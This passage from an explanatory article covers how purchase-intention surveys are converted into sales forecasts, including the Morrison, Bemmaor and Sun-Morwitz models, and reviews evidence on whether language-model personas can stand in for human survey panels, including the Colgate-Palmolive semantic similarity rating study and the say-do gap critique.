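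Kalwani and Silk tested Morrison's model in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*. They asked people to rate the same concepts twice, and the answers were about as consistent as the beta-binomial assumption implies, which supports Morrison's treatment of noise. But the straight line did not fit branded packaged goods, so a forecaster working on a body wash has more reason to trust the uneven rates in the table.

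For total sales, most of the model drops out. The average answer across the whole sample is μ, so the noise and the later changes of mind cancel, leaving the average stated intention minus b. Armstrong and colleagues used this as a forecasting method, taking the bias from the previous period:

share buying now = average intention now − bias last time

### Bemmaor's bounds

The changes of mind cancel only if people who intend to buy and people who don't are equally likely to change. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, gave the two groups different probabilities of changing, ρ(int) for intenders and ρ(non) for non-intenders. In the form that Armstrong and colleagues used for forecasting, his model is

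share buying = μ × {1 + [ρ(non) − ρ(int)] × φ × (1 − μ)}

Here μ is the average true intention, and φ measures how much people differ in their probability of buying. It is 0 when everyone has the same probability and 1 when everyone is certain to buy or certain not to. If non-intenders change their intentions more often than intenders do, more people buy than the average intention implies.

A forecaster who has no purchase data doesn't know the two probabilities, but each must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in the extremes gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of buyers:

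μ × [1 − φ(1 − μ)] and μ × [1 + φ(1 − μ)]

If the average true intention is 20 percent and φ is 0.5, between 12 and 28 percent of people will buy. Bemmaor found that such bounds were consistent with the actual share of buyers in several data sets, and Armstrong and colleagues say they hold for many existing consumer products.

For AuraFoam, the average stated intention is 65 percent. With the parameters assumed above, φ is 1/(1 + α + β), or 0.2, and the bounds are about 60 and 70 percent. The expected trial rate of 28.1 percent is far below both. If a real product had a trial rate that low, changes of mind could not explain the shortfall, even if they all went in one direction. People must have overstated their intentions when surveyed, which the bounds don't account for.

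### Separate rates for separate kinds of people

Morrison and Bemmaor both assigned the same purchase probability to everyone who gave the same answer. In 1992, Morwitz and Schmittlein divided respondents into segments by their demographic characteristics and forecast each segment separately. In general form,

share buying = Σ(g) w(g) × Σ(j) f(g, j) × c(g, j)

where w(g) is the share of the population in segment g, f(g, j) is the share of that segment giving answer j, and c(g, j) is their conversion rate.

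This helps when the mix of people behind an answer changes. Suppose 60 percent of high-income intenders buy, but only 30 percent of others do. If the calibration sample contains equal numbers of each, its overall conversion rate is 45 percent. If 80 percent of intenders in the next survey have high incomes, the correct rate is 54 percent, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

Each extra segment leaves fewer people for estimating a conversion rate. Only 82 households in the 1987 survey planned to buy a computer within six months. Dividing them into five equal segments would leave about 16 in each, and a conversion rate estimated from 16 households has a standard error of around 12 percentage points. Combining groups can therefore produce better forecasts than separating them. Morwitz and Schmittlein found that a single rate for everyone with a plan could forecast better than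 a different rate for each planned purchase date.

### A forecast for each household

Sun and Morwitz went further and estimated a probability for each household. Their model has three parts, which are easiest to follow for the car survey, where both the plan and the purchase were a yes or a no. It starts from the household's characteristics, X, such as its income and the age of its present car. The probability that it truly intends to buy is

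F = Φ(aX − t)

where a contains the weights on the characteristics, t is a threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Next comes the answer. With probability π, which depends on education, the household says yes whatever it intends. The probability of a yes is therefore

P(says yes) = π + (1 − π)F

Finally, the probability of a purchase depends on the same characteristics, possibly with more or less influence than they had on the intention, and on any changes in them after the survey, ΔX:

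P(buys) = Φ(kaX + cΔX − u)

where k, c and u are further values to estimate. The model also allows the unobserved influences on intention and purchase to be correlated, so an answer carries information about the purchase beyond what the household's characteristics reveal. Fitting all three parts to a calibration sample gives a probability of buying for each possible answer. The forecast averages these, weighted by the probability of each answer.

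Sun and Morwitz fitted the model to the earlier surveys and used it to predict self-reported purchases in the later ones. They did the same with their own versions of Morrison's and Bemmaor's models.

| Stated plan | Households | Morrison | Bemmaor | Sun and Morwitz | Actual buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, within 12 months | 95 | 38 | 52 | 43 | 42 |
| No car | 905 | 114 | 43 | 11 | 9 |
| Computer, within 6 months | 82 | 50 | 52 | 62 | 59 |
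| Computer, in months 7 to 12 | 168 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| No computer | 855 | 29 | 45 | 15 | 13 |

The individual model comes closest in every row. Its advantage is largest among households with no plan to buy a car, where Morrison's model predicts twelve times too many purchases. But the comparison is probably too harsh on Morrison's model. Subtracting the 1988 bias from the average intention, as described above, gives a total of about 47 car buyers, close to the actual 51. The version that Sun and Morwitz fitted predicts 152.

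The advantage also shrinks when a company needs only the total number of buyers. For computers, the individual model predicted 142 buyers and Morrison's predicted 138, while the actual number was 136. The individual model's extra detail is more useful to a company that wants to know which households to approach. Among households with a car plan, it correctly predicted whether each would buy in 91 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for Morrison's model and 74 percent for Bemmaor's.

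Sun and Morwitz tested which parts of the model mattered and found that the fit improved most when they added purchase data and allowed for overstated intentions. Allowing for later changes in the household's circumstances helped less, but their data included very few such changes.

### What has to carry over

Every one of these corrections relies on the relation between answers and purchases carrying over from the calibration sample to the people and product in the forecast. In symbols,

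P(buys | answer j) in the new case = P(buys | answer j) in the calibration sample

The forecast can account for changes in the mix of answers because the survey measures them. But it assumes that a "definitely" leads to a purchase as often as it did before. If a recession lowers that conversion rate from 0.75 to 0.55, the AuraFoam trial rate falls from 28.1 to 24.1 percent, and the answers may show no sign of it. The same assumption applies to answers from synthetic respondents.

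The bias method requires only that the overall difference between average intention and purchases stay the same, so errors for particular answers can offset one another. The segment and individual models require the relation between intentions and purchases to hold only among similar people, so they can adjust for a sample that has become richer or older, but not for an influence that nobody recorded.

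Sun and Morwitz's ΔX covers events after the survey, so a forecaster has to predict them or assume they won't happen.

### Intentions against past sales

Even after its bias is removed, a survey is useful only if it predicts purchases better than a forecast that uses no survey. In these data, repeating the previous purchase rate would have given forecasts of 5.0 percent for cars and 12.2 percent for computers, slightly closer to the actual rates than the corrected plans were. This comparison covers only one forecast per product, and the differences are within sampling error.

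Armstrong and colleagues made this comparison with four data sets, three on cars and one on wireless telephone subscriptions. In all four, researchers asked people what they intended to buy and later found out what those same people had bought. The benchmark for cars was no change from the last period. For wireless subscriptions, which were growing, it was growth from the last period at half the past rate.

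They tried four ways of converting the answers. The first used a separate conversion rate for each answer, and the second used just two rates, one for intenders and one for non-intenders. The third was the bias method derived from Morrison's model, and the fourth was Bemmaor's formula. The table gives each method's average error divided by the error from assuming no change, so a figure below 1 means the survey improved the forecast.

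| | US cars, 1987–89 | US cars, 1961–65 | French cars, 1978–87 | US wireless, 1993–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for each answer | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Two rates | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Average intention minus bias | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| Bemmaor's formula | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| All methods combined | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
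| Number of forecasts | 3 | 4 | 10 | 48 |

The wireless figures are ranges because the researchers asked about periods of two, three, six and twelve months. Extrapolating the growth in subscriptions scored 0.96 or 0.97, so every intention-based method beat it too. The overall cut of about a third in the error came from the combined forecast, a simple average of the methods. The combined forecast never beat Bemmaor's formula, but Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect in advance that his formula would do best, and averaging can help a forecaster who doesn't know which method will be most accurate.

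Reducing the error by a third may not be much of an improvement in absolute terms. About 20 percent of the French households bought a car in a typical year. The no-change forecast was off by an average of 0.66 percentage points, and the combined forecast by about 0.46. Whether that difference of a fifth of a percentage point justifies an annual survey depends on how many cars it represents.

Following the same people may also make the survey look more accurate than it is. If a sample happens to include unusually many car buyers, both its plans and its purchases will be high, so the plans help predict even the purchases that are due to chance in who was sampled. The no-change forecast lacks this advantage because it uses the previous year's purchases. In a new sample of 2,500 households, roughly the size of the French panel, a purchase rate of 20 percent has a standard error of 0.8 percentage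 points. That is larger than the no-change forecast's average error, so chance differences between samples could account for much of the survey's advantage in the French panel.

This explanation doesn't work for the 1987–89 car data, which covered more than 120,000 respondents in each period, although those data allowed only three forecasts. For wireless, Armstrong and colleagues also checked the forecasts against subscriptions in a separate sample of households and in a company's figures for the whole market, and intentions still beat extrapolation. This result is also evidence against the idea that the survey predicted well only because answering it had changed what people bought.

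### The contrary result

Schnaars, Lee and Elango (1997), in *The accuracy of the Conference Board's buying plans index*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared consumers' plans to buy durable goods with simple extrapolations over 177 months and found the extrapolations more accurate. The plans came from the Conference Board, a US business research organisation, and the sales figures for cars and houses from industry and government records.

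Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the methods explained the difference. When they applied their bias method to the Conference Board data, extrapolation was still more accurate than intentions for all six series of car and house sales. They then applied the approach of Schnaars and colleagues, which compares percentage changes in intentions and sales, to their own data. Intentions were still more accurate there, so the conflict must come from the data.

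The Conference Board asked a coarse question, whether anyone in the household planned to buy in the next six months, and offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers. It also surveyed only about 3,000 households a month. If 5 percent of them plan to buy a car, chance alone can move that figure by about 0.8 points in either direction, which may hide a real change in demand. The Board never checked what its respondents later bought, so nobody could calculate a conversion rate for each answer. That ruled out three of the four methods that Armstrong and colleagues had used.

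The two findings are compatible if intentions improve a forecast only when researchers ask a detailed question and follow up the people who answered it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the difference most likely came from the question or the sampling, but they couldn't establish which mattered. Companies often have the same sampling problem because they can't link their sales records, which cover the whole market, to a survey of a few hundred people.

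### Why new products are harder

Without past sales, a forecaster can't calculate a new product's bias or conversion rates, which is why Armstrong and colleagues left new products out. Forecasters usually borrow conversion rates from similar products or from industry norms instead. Jamieson and Bass described several different sets of such norms in 1989, so two forecasters can forecast different sales from the same answers.

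Borrowed rates can be badly wrong if the new product is less familiar than the old ones. Suppose the rates in the AuraFoam table came from ordinary shower gels, and people who say they will "definitely" or "probably" buy fragrance capsules do so at half those rates. Trial would then fall from 28.1 to 15.6 percent among people who know the product and can find it, and from 8.4 to 4.7 percent in the whole market, but the company would find this out only after the launch.

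New packaged goods also fail to meet most of the conditions under which Armstrong and colleagues expect intentions to be useful. These are that the purchase matters to the respondent, and that the respondent has a plan, can carry it out and is unlikely to learn anything that changes it. Few people plan which body wash to buy next, respondents can't already have a plan to buy one they have just heard of, and they get new information when they first see its price or smell it.

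Green and Armstrong (2012) are more optimistic in *Demand Forecasting*. They recommend intentions surveys for new products because these products have no past sales. Citing Wright and MacRae (2007), they add that intentions data give unbiased forecasts of demand, so forecasters needn't adjust for response bias. But a method can be unbiased on average and still be wrong for each product. If one product sells 10 points better than its survey implied and another sells 10 points worse, the average error is zero, but both forecasts are inaccurate. Studies have found errors in both directions, as Juster's households bought more cars than they expected to, while Sun and Morwitz's bought fewer than they planned. Green and Armstrong also warn that response error is often large, especially when respondents are new to the situation.

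Sun and Morwitz also tested their model without any purchase data. They assumed that a household's characteristics affect plans and purchases in the same way, and set the correlation between intention and purchase at 0.53, the average from earlier research. The model then predicted 44 buyers among the 95 households with a car plan, close to the actual 42. But they had tried several correlations and reported 0.53 because it predicted best, so this was not a true forecast. They leave open how a forecaster should choose the values in advance.

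They recommend a pilot study where possible, in which researchers survey a small number of people and then record what they buy. AuraFoam's maker could sell a first batch in one city and track purchases by people there who had rated the concept. This takes longer and costs more than a survey, but it gives a conversion rate for AuraFoam itself rather than one taken from other products.

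## The case for replacing survey panels with language-model personas

### Cost, speed and the number of ideas

A survey of real customers can cost many thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) ran similar surveys on language models, each in hours and at a much lower cost. The saving on a whole project is smaller, probably because someone still has to prepare the customer data and interpret the results. Bain, a consultancy that builds synthetic panels for clients, reports in *How Synthetic Customers Bring Companies Closer to the Real Ones* that using them takes half the time and costs a third as much as traditional methods.

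Synthetic respondents let a company test far more ideas, because they don't tire and each extra question costs almost nothing. Human respondents can compare only so many prices and features before they tire, and Bain reports that research teams often finish a study wishing they had tested more. Synthetic respondents can also stand in for people who rarely answer surveys, such as doctors and senior managers. The American Marketing Association's *The Ultimate Research Assistant* (2025) predicts the largest gains for these groups, although it warns that models can be wrong about subjects missing from their training data. Synthetic answers for these groups are also the hardest to check, because few human answers exist for comparison.

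Advocates also argue that human panels are a poor standard. Some respondents answer carelessly, and Bain adds that fraud has increased and bots now fill in surveys, so researchers have to recruit larger samples or pay for quality control.

Even careful respondents tend to rate everything highly. In the concept tests that Maier and colleagues studied, the average rating was 4.0 out of 5, and the concepts' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both figures). If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the average ratings of two 150-person panels has a standard error of about 0.12, so the difference a company sees between two typical concepts may be noise.

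A company can make a synthetic panel as large as it likes, which removes nearly all of this sampling noise. A larger panel doesn't remove any bias in the model's answers, since asking the same model 10,000 times repeats that bias.

INFORMS's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Participants in Some Future Market Research?* (April 2024) answered "Yes", citing 75 to 85 percent agreement with human data. The research appeared in *Marketing Science*, which INFORMS publishes. Most of the evidence since then concerns the harder task of predicting how people will rate or choose products.

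### The Colgate-Palmolive study

Maier and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used 57 surveys from a leading personal-care company, each about a different hypothetical product for the US market. They don't name the company, but two of them work for Colgate-Palmolive. Between 150 and 400 people answered each survey, 9,300 in all, and nobody answered more than one. The researchers tried several models and chose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash because these two gave the most consistent answers.

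They collected ratings in three ways. In the simplest, the model replied with a number from 1 to 5. In the other two, it wrote a short reply, and either a fresh copy of the same model or an embedding model converted that reply into a rating. The embedding version, which uses the formula given earlier, is called semantic similarity rating.

Asking the models for a number failed because they nearly always answered 3, which Maier and colleagues call the "safe" answer. Only an occasional 2 or 4 gave any information about how the products ranked. When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage higher ratings, the distribution became slightly more realistic but the ranking got worse. A single digit also can't show ambiguity. Someone who says "I'd probably buy it" and then praises the price could mean 4 or 5, and semantic similarity rating divides the probability between the two.

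The formula subtracts the lowest of the five similarities because embedding models give fairly similar scores even to opposite statements about buying. Without the subtraction, every reply would produce an almost flat distribution. The side effect is that one rating always gets a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues include an optional constant to offset this, and a second setting, T, that makes the distribution narrower or wider:

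p(r, T) = p(r)^(1/T) / Σₖ p(k)^(1/T)

They kept T at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting T to 0.5 would change the reply's probabilities in the earlier example from 0, 8, 21, 38 and 33 percent to about 0, 2, 14, 47 and 37 percent.

### How they measured agreement

Maier and colleagues compared distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity. For each point on the scale, they calculated the share of respondents at or below it in the human and synthetic panels, found the largest gap between the two, and subtracted that gap from 1. Suppose 5, 5, 15, 40 and 35 percent of people choose ratings 1 to 5, and the synthetic shares are 5, 10, 25, 40 and 20 percent. The cumulative human shares are 5, 10, 25, 65 and 100 percent, and the synthetic ones are 5, 15, 40, 80 and 100 percent. The largest gap is 15 points, so the similarity is .85. If every synthetic respondent had answered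 3, the similarity would be .25.

To compare rankings, they divided the correlation between the products' average human and synthetic ratings by the ceiling mentioned earlier, the correlation between two halves of the human panels. They averaged each over 2,000 random splits:

correlation attainment = average R(human, synthetic) / average R(human, human)

The table shows the results when the models saw the concept slide as an image and had full personas.

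| How the model answered | GPT-4o: correlation attainment | GPT-4o: distributional similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correlation attainment | Gemini 2.0 Flash: distributional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 5 | 82% | .26 | 80% | .39 |
| Written reply, rated by the same model | 85% | .72 | 92% | .59 |
| Written reply, semantic similarity rating | 90% | .88 | 91% | .80 |

Attainment of 90 percent is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of products that the synthetic panel got right. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human panel's at .72, which implies that two human half-panels correlated at roughly .80. The synthetic panel therefore predicted the ratings of a human panel almost as well as another human panel of 75 to 200 people would have.

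Maier and colleagues treat the correlation between two halves of the human sample as the maximum, but a perfect synthetic panel could exceed it because the panel would add no noise of its own. If the two halves correlate at .80, a panel that matched every product's true average would correlate with either half at √.80, or about .89, for an attainment of 112 percent. Measured against that limit, GPT-4o's result would be about 81 percent instead of 90.

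A correlation of .72 would still be very useful for screening. Suppose a company has 100 concepts and can afford to test only ten with people. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the ten concepts with the highest synthetic scores would score about 1.25 standard deviations above average with people. The concept people would like best has roughly a three-in-four chance of being among those ten, compared with one in ten if the company picked at random. Maier and colleagues recommend using their method this way, reserving human panels for the most promising concepts, and say it is not a wholesale replacement for human research.

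### What produced the result

Semantic similarity rating improves distributions more clearly than rankings. When GPT-4o received the product description as text instead of an image, asking it for a number gave a correlation attainment of 90 percent, compared with 83 percent for semantic similarity rating. For Gemini, asking for a number gave 68 percent and semantic similarity rating gave 73. With both models, the written replies used in semantic similarity rating produced far more realistic distributions. A company that only wants a ranking may therefore do just as well by asking for a number, even if nearly all the numbers are 3s.

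The models also seem to have extracted useful details about the products from the slides. Maier and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on half of the surveys and had it predict the ratings in the other half. It reached an attainment of 65 percent, compared with 88 percent for semantic similarity rating. The program knew only the respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, whereas GPT-4o saw the whole slide.

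Maier and colleagues stress that their method needed no training on consumer answers, but they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys and acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work elsewhere. A cleaner test would fix the statements before applying them to new products. The researchers did write new statements for another question in the same surveys, about how relevant the concept was, and Gemini reached 82 percent attainment. This result is encouraging, but it came from the same products and people.

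Maier and colleagues also expect how well the method works to depend on the product category. The models were probably trained on many online discussions of personal care, and the paper warns against relying on synthetic answers in categories that people discuss less. The study therefore gives little support for using synthetic panels on truly unfamiliar products.

### The panel without personas

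Without a persona, Gemini's ratings were distributed more like human ratings but ranked the products poorly. With the most favourable set of reference statements, removing the persona raised distributional similarity from .82 to .91 and the average rating from 3.6 to 4.1, close to the human average, but cut correlation attainment from 92 to 50 percent.

A synthetic panel can match the distribution of human ratings without identifying which products people prefer, because people gave nearly all the products similar ratings. A panel that produced the usual mixture of 4s and 5s whatever the slide showed would match the human distribution for almost every product. The average ratings from the panel without personas varied even less between products than the human averages did. Matching bar charts of human and synthetic ratings are therefore very little evidence that a vendor's panel can choose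 between concepts.

Maier and colleagues conclude that a model without a detailed persona rates products more positively and underuses the information about them. The conversion method, semantic similarity rating, also contributed to the drop. When Gemini rated the same written replies itself, correlation attainment was 64 percent, so the replies contained more information about the products than the method recovered. Removing personas also had a smaller effect when the models read text, with correlation attainment falling from 83 to 47 percent for GPT-4o and from 73 to 57 percent for Gemini.

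Even with personas, a realistic distribution of ratings doesn't show that synthetic respondents differ from one another as people do. The single reply in the earlier example produces a spread of ratings with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so if every persona gave that same reply, the chart would still show a plausible mixture of 3s, 4s and 5s.

### Lower ratings for weak products

Personas made the synthetic panels more critical than people. With semantic similarity rating, the average rating was 3.8 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Gemini. The products' average ratings also varied more than in the human surveys, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Gemini, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for people. The models gave less attractive products particularly low ratings.

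Maier and colleagues see this as a possible advantage. They suggest that people rate weak concepts politely, and that a panel less prone to politeness could help a company tell good concepts from bad ones. But a wider spread of scores doesn't improve a ranking by itself, because doubling the distance between every pair of scores leaves the order unchanged. The lower ratings might also be closer to what people would buy, but the study has no purchase data to check this.

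The synthetic replies were also more detailed than the human ones. When asked what they liked about a concept, people often wrote something like "It's good", while the models' replies included specific concerns about price and effectiveness. Maier and colleagues suggest companies could use these comments to improve their products.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether such reasons match the ones people give. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen concepts and explain their ratings. Synthetic respondents often repeated the selling points on the slide, even when the women they represented had rejected those points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated explanation might treat them as a reason to buy.

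They then tested whether the reasons helped to predict the women's ratings. On 30 difficult cases, predictions were off by an average of 1.3 points when they used the women's own reasons, 1.8 points when they used no reasons, and 2.3 points when they used reasons from a GPT-5-family model. So on these cases the simulated reasons were worse than none. The cases were deliberately hard and covered a single product category, but a company should be careful about redesigning a product in response to synthetic complaints or praise. (Pandey and Jajoo work for the company Kairosity.)

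### Later uses of the method

Pandey and Jajoo also used semantic similarity rating to score purchase intentions, using replies from a newer model, Gemma 4. Their study covered three concepts, which are too few to test a ranking, so it isn't a replication of the main Colgate result.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the conversion step separately, on 69 replies from eight subject areas. Semantic similarity rating assigned the correct rating in 65 to 77 percent of cases and came within one point in at least 91 percent. The wording of the reference statements mattered most, with natural-sounding statements raising accuracy by 29 percentage points compared with formal ones. This makes the hand-adjusted statements in the Colgate study a more serious concern.

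Language models were more accurate at the same conversion, with Claude assigning the correct rating in 87 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 83 percent. But their ratings had only about a quarter of the variance, so an analyst relying on them would underestimate the uncertainty. Analysts choosing a conversion method therefore have to trade accuracy on individual replies against a realistic spread of ratings.

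The strongest evidence for the method still comes from people with a stake in it. PyMC Labs has presented a Synthetic Consumers Platform that builds on the Colgate research. An independent test on new products, with the reference statements fixed in advance, would be more informative than another analysis of the same 57 surveys.

### Willingness to pay

Other researchers have asked models to choose between products instead of rating them. Like the Colgate study, the tests below compare synthetic answers with survey answers, not with purchases.

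Brand and colleagues used conjoint analysis, in which respondents repeatedly choose between products with different features and prices. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature and each extra dollar affects the choice. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar gives the willingness to pay for it. In their pilot study with an early GPT model, fluoride raised the appeal of a toothpaste by 1.647 units and each dollar lowered it by 0.484, so the implied willingness to pay for fluoride was

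1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40

An earlier human survey had found $3.27. For aluminium-free deodorant, the model's figure was $0.91 and the human figure was $1.97. The human survey's estimates were consistent with actual market outcomes, so this comparison, unlike most others, is indirectly linked to behaviour.

The main study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, since superseded, and five new surveys of about 300 people each. Brand and Ngwe work for Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. For laptop storage and memory, the model's estimates were 64 to 90 percent of the human ones. But its estimate for fluoride was $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people, even though no toothpaste in the study cost more than $2.99. Its answers also favored smaller laptop screens and were unfavorable to MacBooks, while human respondents preferred larger screens and liked MacBooks.

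New features caused larger errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a value of about $1,074 for a laptop's built-in projector, almost three times the human figure. They also favoured pancake-flavoured toothpaste, which people would have accepted only at a discount of about $7. Answers from the newer GPT-4o implied a value of $333 for the projector, close to the human estimate, so some of these errors may shrink as models improve. But one feature is weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-4o is now outdated.

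Brand and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on human answers about ordinary toothpastes and laptops. Its estimate for the projector moved close to the human one, and its estimate for pancake toothpaste correctly became negative, though only by $2.40. But training on laptop answers made most of its estimates for tablets worse. Human data improved the model's estimates for a new feature of a familiar product, but not for a different product with the same features.

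In their October 2025 abstract, Brand and colleagues called the model's estimates realistic and comparable to those from human studies. In the April 2026 version, they write that the estimates are sometimes comparable but often inaccurate, and occasionally have the wrong sign. They now recommend language models as a supplement to human research and explicitly not as a substitute.

### Repeating an earlier survey

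Bain reports better results with a newer model, Gemini 3.0. For a consumer technology company, it built digital twins from 1,500 customers' earlier answers, then gave them the tasks from a large conjoint study it had excluded from their data. The twins reproduced about 90 percent of the study's key outcomes, including how important each feature was to people. The strength of that result depends on which outcomes count as key and how close a match has to be.

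In what Bain calls a backtest, the outcome it held back was a survey result, not sales. Bain treats a human survey as the "ground truth" even though it lists people saying one thing and doing another among the faults of such surveys. Its advice is more modest than the 90 percent figure might suggest. It recommends that companies begin by using synthetic customers to narrow down their options, and reserve human research for the most valuable questions.

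Reproducing a survey's overall results is easier than predicting each person's choices, because individual errors can cancel out. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested how well models predict individual choices, using a home-heating survey of 561 people in the UK. Each person had made six choices among three options, such as a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, and the models had to predict the sixth. The data were unpublished, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

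The best model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 77 percent of the choices correctly when given the person's first five choices. Without them it predicted 47 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 60 percent for a conventional statistical model of choice. GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral never exceeded 51 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over the others suggests that they might do better.

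Some of the improvement may come from people repeating themselves, since someone who has chosen a gas boiler five times will often choose it again. Adding the person's demographics and attitudes to the five earlier choices lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 72 percent. The models also chose gas boilers and unrenovated homes less often than people did, and in every test their distribution of choices differed significantly from people's.

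Wang and colleagues judged that the models did not perform well enough to simulate surveys in practice. The 77 percent result also required five answers from each person on the same subject, so it is of limited help to a company that wants to avoid paying for a human panel.

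## The argument that synthetic respondents inherit the say-do gap

A synthetic panel can match a human survey perfectly and still give a poor sales forecast. Critics argue that the way companies build and test these panels makes this the normal result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Language models learn mostly from what people write, including what they write about themselves, and very little from records of what people do.
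2. Developers tune synthetic panels to agree with surveys and judge them by that agreement.
3. Survey answers depart from purchases.
4. A panel that agrees perfectly with a survey therefore departs from purchases by the same amount.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in detail. They argue that comparisons with surveys "test the wrong thing" for most commercial uses, because clients want to know what people will do. Four of the seven researchers work for Artificial Societies, which builds synthetic populations.

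On this view, the panel inherits the survey's forecasting error rather than the say-do gap itself. A synthetic respondent that reproduced the gap would say yes in the survey and then often fail to buy, as people do, and a forecaster could count its simulated purchases. Kutzner and colleagues instead expect models to behave, at best, "as if people did what they said".

The conclusion follows from just the third premise and the assumption of perfect agreement. In the earlier equation, L − B = (L − S) + (S − B), perfect agreement makes L − S zero, so L − B equals the say-do gap, S − B. This holds even for a model trained entirely on till receipts, if its answers happen to match the survey. The first premise supports a further claim, that models cannot do better than a survey.

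### What the training text contains

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, write that internet text reflects what people say online rather than what they do in the real world. Michael Hussey, founder of the audience-data company StatSocial, argues more bluntly in the trade press article *Synthetic Audiences Don't Model People* that synthetic audiences model how people get talked about online.

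The people who write in public are also unusual, and they choose what to reveal. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) raises this problem and suggests further training on survey data. That could make a panel more representative of the population, but it would also make the panel's answers more like survey answers, which have their own say-do gap.

The premise goes too far if it means that training text contains no information about behaviour. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that people often write about what they have done. These accounts are usually more straightforward than statements of what people will do, though Numerator's survey of buyers showed that they aren't always accurate. Training text also includes sales figures, product reviews and research on the say-do gap, so a model may well be able to report that people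 buy less than they say they will.

But some behaviour rarely gets written down. Reviews come mostly from buyers, and a shopper who picks up a body wash, sees the price and puts it back is unlikely to post about it.

A study of misinformation suggests how such omissions could matter. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had models answer a survey using the profiles of real participants. The simulated answers depended far too much on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on the person's social network, which did help to predict the human answers. The researchers also found many passages in an open training corpus linking misinformation to several of the same attitudes, though they don't claim that the text caused the distortion. If something similar happens with shopping, a persona's answers would depend too much on its opinions about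 plastic waste and too little on where the shop shelves the bottle.

### How developers tune and judge panels

The second premise describes most of the work so far. The Colgate-Palmolive study, for example, compared synthetic answers only with survey answers. Kutzner and colleagues point out that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory uses, such as checking the wording of a question, to support predictions about how people will respond to a new product.

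Tuning can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, a developer who judges the three panels against the survey will keep the one that gave 60 percent and discard the one that gave 45 percent, which came closest to sales. Repeating this choice for many products would steer synthetic panels towards the survey's error, even if the model could have predicted sales more accurately.

Some studies, however, have compared synthetic respondents with real buying behaviour. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers in sales conversations with real ones whose payments were on record, and Research World and Kim and colleagues report tests against grocery purchases. Chen's study predates Kutzner and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, researchers have validated synthetic samples against behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games. The premise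 therefore describes common practice, which developers can change, not what models are capable of.

The third premise has strong support, but the error can go in either direction. Juster's households bought more cars than they expected to, so a panel that matched their answers would have forecast too few sales.

### What agreement with a survey leaves open

The argument holds for purchase levels even when the synthetic panel doesn't match the survey exactly. If a survey overstates purchases by 40 points and a synthetic panel is within 5 points of the survey, the panel overstates purchases by 35 to 45 points.

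Rankings are much less constrained. In this invented example, two synthetic panels are each 5 points away from the survey on every product.

| Product | People who say they will buy | Panel A | Panel B | People who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 45% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| 4 | 60% | 65% | 55% | 19% |

Both panels correlate with the survey at .91, and the survey correlates with purchases at .54. Yet Panel A correlates with purchases at .84 and Panel B at only .15. Panel A gives higher scores than the survey to the two products that sell best and lower scores to the other two, whereas Panel B does the reverse. A developer who had only the survey couldn't tell which panel was better. (Both still average 45 percent, against 12.5 percent for purchases, so neither gets the level right.)

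The general limits come from a short derivation. Rescale the synthetic scores l, the survey scores s and the purchases b so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r₁ be the correlation between l and s, and r₂ the correlation between s and b. Each of the other two variables can then be split into a part that follows the survey and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

l = r₁s + e

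b = r₂s + u

The remainders have variances of 1 − r₁² and 1 − r₂². Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

corr(l, b) = r₁r₂ + cov(e, u)

A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the correlation between synthetic scores and purchases must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If r₁ is .9 and r₂ is .53, the range is .477 ± .370, or about .11 to .85. A synthetic panel at the bottom of that range would be nearly useless for predicting sales, while one at the top would predict them far better than the survey does.

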